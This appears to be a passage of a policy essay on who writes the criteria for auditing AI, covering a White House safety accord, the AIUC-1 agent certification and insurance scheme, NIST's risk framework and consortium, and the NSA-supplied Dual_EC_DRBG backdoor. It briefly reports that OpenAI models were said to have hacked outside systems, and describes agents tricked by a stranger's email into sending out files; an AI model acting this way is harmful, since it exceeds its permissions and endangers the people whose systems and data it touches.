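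The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December, a month before their minimum standards are due. But ISAE 3000 calls for suitable criteria to exist before an auditor accepts a job. An auditor hired on the deadline might have only a draft of the standards to work from, or might sign a contract to plan the work and do the audit itself later. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

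Hiring the auditor first could help, because an experienced auditor can warn a company that a draft is too vague to test while there is still time to change it. But the more the auditor contributes to the draft, the more the later audit becomes a review of the auditor's own advice.

Each company is responsible for its own standards. The December commitments concern "minimum internal standards" and do not bind the six signatories to a shared document or name an auditor. In September the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices, so those meetings may still produce a common text. The Forum's reports would be a natural basis for one, since four of the signatories helped produce them, but those four would then be writing standards for the other two as well.

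No one can enforce the accord as a contract. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving their customers and might treat a broken public promise as deception.

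The auditors' findings will go to a committee of the company's board. The four layers do not include publication, although the signatories say that together they will give customers and the public confidence. A developer could apparently withhold an unfavourable AI audit without breaking its commitments. A public company's financial auditor also deals mainly with a committee of directors, but its opinion is published in the annual report.

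### The argument that developers know best

Supporters of this arrangement have a serious case, starting with the developers' knowledge of their own models. After the signing, Trump told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. The Forum similarly says its work draws on the technical and operational expertise of its members. Since March 2025 those members have also had an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and worrying new capabilities, little of which an outside drafter would see.

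Writing a workable criterion for a safeguard requires understanding how the safeguard fails, and the developers' engineers understand that best. This is a reason to involve them in writing the standards, but not to give them the final say on how many dangerous requests a safeguard may let through, which depends on how much risk the public ought to bear. The PCAOB separates providing expertise from making the final decision by keeping accountants in a minority on its board.

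A company may also know about a danger and not act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an outside standard would have helped the people who raised those warnings more than another internal one, because their managers could not have waived it.

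The financial stakes make such arguments harder to win. In the same week, according to Basu, a leaked prospectus set out Anthropic's path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A standard that delayed a major release could cost either company a great deal. Both companies seem to care about more than money. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of catastrophic risks from its technology, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But even a well-meaning company may hesitate to set itself a strict threshold that its rivals can ignore. A common standard would address that problem, which self-set standards leave in place.

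The second argument is speed. The companies' minimum standards are due four months after they signed the accord, and a company can revise an internal document in weeks when a new model makes it obsolete. No public body has come near that pace. But public standard-setters spend much of their time publishing drafts and answering objections, and the companies have not committed to doing either. A company free to revise its standards this way could also relax a threshold shortly before it was due to release a model that could not meet it.

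Supporters also present the accord as a first step. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing development among the signatories, both called it "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated it more as complete and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

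It is unclear how soon laws will follow. Trump opposes federal legislation, Duball reports, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive" and said that advances in the technology had overtaken an earlier House report on AI. Several bills in Congress would still have a federal regulator write the standards. If one passes, the regulator would learn from a year or two of company standards and audits which requirements are practical. The companies would also have a finished text to defend, which could outlast their authority to write it, as the AICPA's standards did.

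### Who counts as an independent auditor

Even supporters of self-regulation see gaps in the accord. The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that is usually wary of new rules. Writing on its behalf in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

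Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If the major risks lay outside that scope, customers could easily mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. If the evaluator had also helped to design the controls, its objectivity would be in doubt.

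Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai cites AIUC-1, a standard owned by a company that insures AI, as an example of progress. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary by a working auditor, argues that rules also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

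Both writers would gain from what they recommend. Schellman, the firm Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance. If the accord required accreditation, established audit firms would win work, possibly at the expense of small research groups that are good at testing models but have never sought accreditation. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" currently leaves room for both. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither set of skills qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system.

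Because these critics are self-interested, their remedy needs closer examination than their complaint. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a conflict of interest, whoever points this out. Accreditation would only partly address that conflict, since an accredited auditor still wants to keep its clients. It also wouldn't change the criteria, so even a fully qualified and independent auditor would still be checking each developer against that developer's own standards.

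Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and does not sell audits, rejects the entire approach. He argues, in remarks to NPR quoted by Duball, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. On this view, better auditors would not help much because the companies would still have the same reasons to hurry.

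### A possible authority of their own

Some of the developers have considered a more formal arrangement. The day before the signing, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the three companies were planning a body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Stan adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

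FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. It is a much stronger form of self-regulation than the Forum, but its strength comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. Without help from Congress, three AI companies could copy FINRA's committees and rulebook, but they could not compel a rival to join, and a member facing expulsion would lose little if it could carry on selling its models.

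The companies' minimum standards are due about two weeks before the deadline for the White House's AI task force. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, so its deadline falls in mid-February 2027. It has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report that will cover, among other things, "model control and accountability".

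## AIUC-1: a standard owned by a company that insures AI

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, owns the standard and sells insurance for agents that meet it. The standard comes from neither the developers under audit nor a public body. AIUC's founders say the insurance gives the company a financial reason to keep the standard strict, which developers who write their own standards don't have.

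### Who writes AIUC-1 and what it requires

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026) reports that it had raised $40 million by September 2026.

AIUC drafts the standard with advice from a consortium of corporate security chiefs. The members seem to have no binding vote, since AIUC describes itself as the standard's developer. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, says the consortium has more than 250 members. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium, lists Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle among the companies involved. A bank that buys agents has good reason to want a demanding standard, because it suffers if an agent leaks its data. But Salesforce and Oracle also sell agents. One adviser, the voice-AI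 company ElevenLabs, was the first to earn the certificate.

The July 15, 2026 version of AIUC-1 is attached to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. That version has 51 requirements, some of them optional, in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Many require a policy or a record, as a management-system standard would. Others require technical safeguards, such as limits on the tools an agent can use. Six requirements call for outside experts to test the agent every three months, for example by trying to make it take unauthorised actions or state falsehoods.

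The 51 requirements include no limit on how often an agent may fail these tests. An auditor could use the requirements to confirm that a test took place, but not to decide whether blocking 97% of dangerous requests was good enough. AIUC, which reviews the results before issuing a certificate, appears to make that decision.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, far more often than international standards bodies usually revise theirs. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, which companies had begun to use widely. Anyone can read the current text and a log of past changes online, so outsiders can at least see when AIUC has loosened a requirement.

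### How an agent gets its certificate

The company seeking a certificate chooses which agent to submit. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company also decides what counts as one. A software company could certify a simple help-desk agent and leave out the one that moves money, and a careless customer might not notice.

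The rest of the process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC first looks for gaps between the company's practices and the standard, then helps the company close them. Next, AIUC tests the agent against simulated attacks. Mindgard says there are more than 5,000 test scenarios, but that many are variations on the same attack. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence on the company's controls.

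The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC retests the agent each quarter. Zeltser advises customers to ask for the latest retest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Mindgard found no published rule on what happens to a company that fails a retest or how long it has to fix the problem.

Sigman and Desai both work for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. Desai praised AIUC-1 but questioned the objectivity of evaluators who help design the controls they assess. By Sigman's account, AIUC does something close to this when it helps clients fix their weaknesses and then tests the result. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant.

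AIUC also decides who may audit against its standard. A new audit firm has provisional accreditation until one of its audits has been observed under AIUC's scheme, and then gets full accreditation. Sensiba completed this process in November 2026. For ISO/IEC 42001, a rival certificate that covers how a company manages AI, separate accreditation bodies approve the certifiers. No outside body checks the accreditation of AIUC's auditors.

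### The joint offering with the accountants

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the better-known AICPA, the accountants' association that wrote the rules for public-company audits before the PCAOB existed. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations announced what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the review as a combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2.

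SOC 2 is an examination in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over its information systems. A business that wants an outside software company to store its payroll data may ask for a SOC 2 report first. The examination can show whether the software company limits which employees can open the payroll files. It does not cover risks specific to AI agents, such as a stranger's email tricking an agent into sending the files out.

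If each organisation keeps its existing role, they divide the work as follows.

| Task | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | AICPA | AIUC, with advice from its consortium |
| Examining the company's controls | A licensed accountant | An auditor accredited by AIUC |
| Testing the agent | Outside the examination's scope | AIUC |
| Issuing the result | The accountant, as a report | AIUC, as a certificate |

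Under this division, the AICPA brings recognition and a large profession to do the work, but AIUC keeps control of everything specific to agents. The AICPA also has an interest in the offering's success, which would bring its members business.

AIUC updates its criteria four times a year, while the AICPA revises its own slowly and after public comment. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that an AICPA working group is updating the SOC 2 criteria and taking comments until January 15, 2027. Outsiders have about eleven weeks to comment on the draft, nearly as long as AIUC takes to produce a new version. The SOC 2 and agent halves of a joint report could therefore diverge.

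The AICPA's involvement also does not remove the conflict of interest in letting a company choose its own auditor. Zeltser says that audit firms compete for repeat business in SOC 2 too, and that promises of a "fast and easy" examination have damaged SOC 2's credibility.

### Why an insurer might keep its standard strict

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that governments find it hard to write good rules for AI, and that leaving the job to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also fails because they were already retreating from voluntary commitments. Kvist proposes using insurance to create financial incentives, as car insurers do when they charge less for cars with airbags.

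Suppose a company sells a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Its customers want to know who will pay if the agent refunds the wrong people, so the company looks for insurance. An insurer offers a lower premium if the agent passes an audit. If the audit's criteria are too lenient, agents that pass will make expensive mistakes and the insurer will pay for them, so it has a reason to find out which flaws in the agents caused the claims and to tighten the criteria. Companies that want to keep the lower premium then have to fix those flaws, even if no regulator requires it.

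This is a good argument in principle. An insurer loses money if it writes a lenient standard, whereas a trade body of developers saves its members money by doing so. An insurer also sees claims from many companies, so it may know more about common failures than any one of them. It also has a reason to revise an outdated test before the next claim arrives, which would reduce technical lag.

The argument assumes that the organisation writing the standard pays for failures, and that the failures people care about lead to claims. Neither assumption holds fully for AIUC-1.

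### Who pays when a certified agent fails

Mindgard explains that AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and signs up customers on behalf of a licensed insurer, in return for a commission. The insurer pays the claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* identifies it as Beazley, which operates in the Lloyd's of London market. AIUC may also earn a bonus when claims are low, so it loses some income if certified agents fail often, but Beazley bears the direct loss.

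Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm in AIUC's position certifies 100 agents a year for $40,000 each and sells a policy with a $100,000 premium for each agent. It keeps 15% of the premiums as commission and gets another 5% if claims stay low. If a strict standard keeps claims low, the firm earns $4 million in fees, $1.5 million in commission and a $500,000 bonus, a total of $6 million.

Suppose the firm relaxes the standard and attracts 20 more clients, but the weaker agents cause an extra $5 million in claims. The firm loses its bonus, but its fees rise to $4.8 million and its commission to $1.8 million, so it earns $6.6 million, which is $600,000 more than before. Its insurer loses millions. If the firm had kept the whole premium and paid the claims itself, the same decision would have cost it $2.2 million, because the new clients would have brought in $2.8 million in fees and premiums,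 less than the $5 million in extra claims.

The real figures could support the opposite conclusion. AIUC publishes no list price for certification, and the terms of its commission are not public. The insurer can also protect itself. According to AgentInsured, insurers in this kind of arrangement at Lloyd's limit the risks their agents may accept and can audit the agents' decisions. If the insurer kept losing money, it would probably end the partnership, and AIUC would lose its commissions and much of the reason for its certificate. AIUC does therefore face pressure, but the pressure comes late and depends on how closely Beazley monitors it.

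Certification and insurance are also separate products, so a company can buy the certificate to satisfy its customers without buying a policy. If that company's agent fails, neither AIUC nor Beazley pays anything. The incentive therefore weakens as AIUC sells more certificates without policies.

There has been little time to see how this works in practice, because ElevenLabs bought the first policy backed by AIUC-1 only in February 2026. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from false statements by the company's voice agents, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. Agents like these will probably produce enough small claims within a few years to show whether certified agents fail less often.

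### Harms that the insurance does not reach

Insurers will learn much less from claims about rare disasters. An insurance policy pays only up to a limit and only for the kinds of harm it covers. Neely repeats the company's warning that a $20 coding agent could do $200 million of damage. If the policy's limit were $10 million, the insurer would have no direct financial reason to care about the other $190 million. An agent that helped someone make a biological weapon could cause harm far beyond any insurer's ability to pay, and most victims would have no contract with the company that sold the agent.

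An insurer can also respond to a danger without making anyone safer, by raising the premium, lowering the limit or excluding the danger from the policy. Neely sees exclusions as useful because a company director who reads them learns which risks the insurer refused to take. That helps the director more than it helps a member of the public injured by an excluded failure.

AIUC-1 is weakest where one would expect from this reasoning. Outside experts must test every three months for false statements and unsafe use of tools, both of which can easily lead to insurance claims. For catastrophic misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a company need only "implement or document guardrails", and the standard requires no regular outside test specifically for such misuse. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy requirements in this part of the standard.

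A more innocent explanation is that most companies that sell agents build them on a frontier developer's model, and may have to rely on that developer's safeguards against weapons misuse. But then a certificate for the agent provides little evidence about whether those safeguards work. AIUC itself stresses that testing a model cannot establish that an agent built on it is safe, and the reverse is also true. AIUC-1 is therefore a poor substitute for criteria written to audit the frontier developers themselves.

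Agents that share a model create another problem for the insurer. One flaw in a popular model could cause failures at hundreds of certified companies in the same week, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently. In a document that disclosed its commercial interest, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become a source of "correlated false confidence". The warning would apply to AIUC itself if AIUC-1 became the usual standard, because every certified agent would have passed the same company's tests.

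### The credit rating agencies

Critics of AIUC most often compare it with credit rating agencies, which grade bonds and other debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. The company issuing the debt chooses the agency and pays for the rating that investors rely on, so an agency that grades strictly can lose the fee to a more generous rival.

Before 2008, rating agencies gave their highest grades to many securities built from risky home loans. When borrowers stopped paying, investors who had trusted the grades lost heavily. Zeltser says the payment arrangement contributed to the inflated ratings. The agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. That mistake is relevant to AI because agents that share a model can also fail together.

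AIUC's founders reject the comparison with rating agencies because their company loses income when certified agents fail, while a rating agency did not insure the debts it graded. AIUC's commission does give it a stronger incentive to certify carefully than reputation alone, though a weaker one than paying the claims would. The agencies stood to lose future business if their ratings proved worthless, and that risk did not make them rate carefully in time. The comparison is also partly AIUC's own, since TBPN Digest reports that the company modelled its standard on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, one of the largest agencies.

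AIUC combines more roles than a rating agency did. It writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, helps clients prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman, cited by Zeltser, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A client that fails might buy neither the certificate nor the policy, and an auditor that objects to a lenient reading of the criteria could lose its accreditation.

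Some of these roles would be easy to separate. An outside body could accredit the auditors, as happens with ISO/IEC 42001, and a different company could run the tests. If the insurer that pays the claims could also veto changes to the standard, the arrangement would be closer to the one Kvist describes. But these changes wouldn't give the insurer a reason to care about harms its policies exclude, so the public would still need someone else to write the criteria for those.

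## NIST: a government laboratory that drafts with a consortium of companies

A public agency could write criteria for the harms that insurance policies exclude, since it has no certificates or policies to sell. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, is the government's measurement laboratory. It tests technologies, publishes guidance and helps private standards organisations write their documents. It does not regulate AI companies, so they can ignore its AI guidance unless a law or a contract requires them to follow it.

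NIST's drafters are government employees, and Congress pays for most of NIST's work through annual appropriations. Politicians therefore have direct influence over the drafters' salaries, while the companies under audit do not. During one lapse in funding, NIST stopped updating most of its website, according to a notice at the top of NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

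### A framework without pass marks

In January 2023 NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Congress had ordered it in a 2020 law. Developing it took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST asked the public for information, published a concept paper and two drafts for comment, and held three workshops. It put the feedback online, so anyone can check who asked for which change. This process was faster and more open than the usual one for international standards.

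The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (what a system is for and whom it might harm), measure (testing) and manage (acting on the results). Each function has a list of outcomes to achieve. One outcome in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* is that a system "is demonstrated to be safe" and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". Another is that the organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerance, so the framework does not set a pass mark. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) confirms that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

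The safeguard that let through 30 of 1,000 dangerous requests would achieve the outcome if the company had documented a tolerance of 50, but not if it had documented a tolerance of 10. An auditor can confirm that the tolerance exists, that a manager approved it and that the test results fall below it. To judge whether the tolerance is appropriate, the auditor has only NIST's advice that organisations should follow existing laws and professional rules and, where there are none, "define reasonable risk tolerance". The framework also lets companies use either independent assessors or their own experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

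The framework's one strong statement is that an organisation should stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, until it can manage them. But the organisation itself decides whether it can manage them.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that a company could comply fully with NIST's framework and still not know whether its system was safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. Aviation regulators, it points out, issue airworthiness certificates rather than merely asking airlines to describe their risks. This is correct, but Congress had asked NIST for a voluntary resource, not a licensing scheme. NIST also had a good reason to leave out thresholds, because the framework covers every use of AI, and a 3% failure rate that hardly matters in a film recommender could kill people in a hospital. NIST acknowledged, too, that experts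 had not agreed on reliable ways to measure many AI risks.

The gap remains for an auditor, whatever the reason for it. NIST's procedure is probably transparent enough for auditors to presume its criteria suitable under ISAE 3000, but they can't reasonably presume the same of a number that the audited company filled in itself. Nonnecke (2024), who directs a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* that the framework's flexibility leaves the people who apply it unsure what good practice is. Nonnecke also worries that early audits based on such frameworks will set bad precedents before anyone has worked out better ones.

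NIST can add detail through "profiles", which adapt the framework to a particular use. Its 2024 profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, identifies 12 areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The generative AI profile only makes suggestions, but a profile is a natural place to set thresholds, because the objection that uses differ too much is weaker when the scope is narrower. A profile for half a dozen frontier developers, all building similar models, would have a very narrow scope.

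NIST's framework sets no pass marks, but a law can still give it legal weight. Colorado's original AI Act let companies cite the framework as the basis of a legal defence, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The state repealed and replaced the act in 2026. If the provision had survived, a company accused of harming someone could have cited in its defence a process built around a risk tolerance it had chosen itself.

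### Drafts for other organisations to finish

Since March 2025 NIST has also been writing "zero drafts", which are detailed proposals for standards that other bodies will finish and adopt. NIST says it started the project because people wanted AI standards sooner and wanted a wider range of experts to help write them. These aims tend to conflict, so NIST's approach is to consult widely before the formal process begins and then hand over a well-developed text.

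NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to prioritise. For each topic it chooses, it publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a draft and revises it after more comments. It then submits the result to a standards organisation. Anyone can comment by email, and organisations can host listening sessions where people respond in person. NIST staff decide what goes into the draft.

NIST first offered four topics and chose two of them for the pilot: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. The documentation draft is further along. Its first full version, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026 and was open for comment until September 16. NIST will send the finished draft to the committee that represents the United States in the AI work of ISO/IEC, a pair of international bodies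 in which each country has one vote.

An auditor could use this document more easily than the framework. It lists the fields that "shall" appear in a public description of a model, and a company may claim to conform only if its description meets those requirements. Two auditors reading the same description should reach the same verdict, though they would be checking the company's documentation and not its safeguards.

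The draft also leaves out whole systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. It doesn't cover a separate filter that screens a model's answers for dangerous content, so the company in the example might publish a conforming description without mentioning its safeguard. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected to the same limit in NIST's earlier outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how the parts of a system interact. NIST kept the limit because it considers practice in documenting whole systems too immature to standardise, but it invited suggestions for widening the scope.

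The draft on testing matters more for audits, but it was still only an outline in July 2026. NIST plans a general framework in which organisations define their own requirements and objectives, without a focus on specific test methods. An auditor would again find no threshold, and perhaps no agreed way to choose the 1,000 requests.

NIST took 16 months to get from announcing the project to its first full draft. If NIST submits the final version in early 2027 and the international process takes its usual three years, the standard would appear in 2030, five years after NIST started. The project is meant to shorten that wait, and a mature text may well pass through the committees sooner, but no zero draft has yet completed the process.

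NIST also gives up control when it submits a draft. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) said the agency would have no more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor. The 2026 draft is slightly more assertive, saying NIST expects to contribute heavily while remaining "just one voice among many". Companies that failed to weaken a requirement during NIST's public consultation can therefore try again in the committees, where following the work costs more and fewer outsiders attend.

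### Who sits in the consortium

NIST gets some of its advice from a consortium it set up in early 2024 around the US AI Safety Institute. The institute, which grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, was meant to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the founding notice, invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST accepted suitable applicants first come, first served, so it had no quotas to balance companies against universities or consumer groups.

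By December 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members. The list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026 has 190 entries. The table sorts them roughly by type.

| Type of member | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including law and accounting firms | 99 | 52% |
| Universities and their institutes | 44 | 23% |
| Other non-profits | 31 | 16% |
| Trade and industry bodies | 14 | 7% |
| Government bodies | 2 | 1% |

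Companies and their trade bodies account for 113 of the 190 entries, a clear majority even though a few entries could go in another row and three universities appear twice. All six companies in the White House accord belong to the consortium, as do all six members of the Frontier Model Forum and the Forum itself. Accounting firms that would like to sell AI audits, including Deloitte, EY and PwC, are also members. Members from outside business include groups that often criticise the industry, such as the World Privacy Forum and the National Fair Housing Alliance, along with METR and other non-profits that test frontier models.

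This majority matters less than it would on a standards committee, because the founding notice gives members no vote on what NIST publishes. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists the consortium as one of four sources of input to the drafts, along with emails, listening sessions and a standards coordination group. The risk is closer to the "cultural capture" that Moss and Carpenter describe. NIST staff who work with company engineers all week may come to share the engineers' view of which tests are reasonable. A member that can lend models and testing equipment also has more to offer NIST than a civil-rights group with a staff of five.

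Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. No one can join in a personal capacity, and the agreement must name every employee who takes part, even informally. NIST screens all applicants.

The agreement now also limits what members may say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, gives members a short approved text about the consortium and tells them to make no further public statements. Members who want to publish an opinion article are to send NIST the draft for clearance. NIST has a legitimate interest in stopping companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement, and the approved text says NIST endorses no product. But the rule seems to restrict much more than advertising. A member who thought developers were steering a working group would apparently need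 NIST's permission to say so in public, although the founding notice promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

The consortium's output so far has been modest. In 2024 it worked on generative AI risk, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and model security. At their first in-person meeting that December, members presented a voluntary template for reporting on risk management, research on evaluating whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse. An auditor could use the template to check whether a company had reported on its risks, but not whether it had controlled them.

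Nearly eighteen months later, in May 2026, NIST relaunched the consortium with six task groups. Two cover testing and documentation, the subjects of the zero drafts. Two others work on the science of evaluation, and another has restarted the earlier work on chemical and biological security. The last, a joint project with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. NIST expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests the consortium had done little for some time.

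NIST has not explained why the list is a hundred entries shorter than the membership it reported in 2024. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement to stay, so some may have refused the new terms and others may not have finished the paperwork.

### New priorities under a new president

The amendments reflect a change of administration. In early 2025 NIST sent new instructions to the AI Safety Institute's research partners. Citing a report in Wired, Smith (2025) writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that the instructions told scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in models' outputs.

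Smith, who runs a responsible-AI programme at Berkeley, objects that researchers can measure bias. A study by Smith and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies were 25% worse for demeaning content when people wrote in varieties of English other than standard American and British. NIST's own record supports the point. It has tested facial recognition software since 2002, and NTIA credits those tests with showing that accuracy can differ by race and gender. The administration was entitled to set research priorities, but an agency that stops looking for a type of failure will not write criteria for it, and auditors who rely on the agency will probably miss it too.

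In February 2025 Fortune (2025) considered whether the administration would gut the institute, and noted that this would seem inconsistent with the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing. The institute survived, but later that year the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 the consortium also dropped "safety" from its name and made promoting the use of American AI one of its aims. An organisation that promotes a technology has a reason to avoid writing a standard that many of the technology's makers would fail. Still, the return of the chemical and biological group shows that some work on severe risks has continued under the new name.

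The White House also influences the framework's text. According to a notice NIST has since added to its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One heading in the 2023 version calls for organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". A company that had built its AI policy around the framework would lose part of its audit criteria because of an election, not new evidence. The revision was still in progress in 2026.

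These edits show how little protects NIST's AI guidance from the President. The PCAOB's standards also change when leadership changes, but the board must vote to adopt each amendment and the SEC must approve it. NIST answers to the Commerce Secretary, and the White House can direct it to revise its guidance.

### Early access to new models

CAISI's most direct contact with frontier developers is through testing. On May 5, 2026, the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. NIST's drafters could learn things about unreleased models from this testing that they would not learn from public comments, and so depend less on what companies choose to tell them. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked CAISI's findings could presumably stop cooperating, which gives CAISI a reason to be tactful.

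A month later Trump signed an executive order that set up a wider process. Developers of "covered frontier models" may give the government access for 30 days before release, and the government can raise concerns privately. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer can skip the process, or take part and release the model whatever the government finds. Bills in Congress would give a federal agency binding powers, but none has become law.

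The order assigned the decision about which models count as "covered" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The director was to consult several other officials and produce a framework within 60 days. EY does not name CAISI among the bodies taking part in that decision, though CAISI is the government's specialist centre for testing AI.

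One reason to involve the NSA is that the order followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software, and the NSA knows far more about such flaws than most agencies. But Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, who otherwise called the order a step in the right direction, said that giving the NSA's director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Londono feared that the government could use the process against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

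### Dual_EC_DRBG and the NSA

NIST has relied on the NSA's expertise before, with bad results. Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict the numbers a computer used to make a secret key can work out the key. In 2006 NIST published guidance recommending four methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, called P and Q. There is a rule for adding points on the curve, so one can multiply a point by a whole number *s* by adding it to itself *s* times. Going backwards, from the result to *s*, is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s* and does two things with it:

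- It calculates *s*Q and releases most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output.
- It calculates *s*P and keeps the horizontal coordinate as its next secret number.

This is safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But suppose whoever chose the points picked them so that P = *e*Q, and kept *e*. That person sees some output, recovers the point *s*Q and multiplies it by *e*. Since *e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P, the result reveals the generator's next secret number, which lets that person predict all later output. The generator's output leaves out 16 binary digits of each coordinate, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

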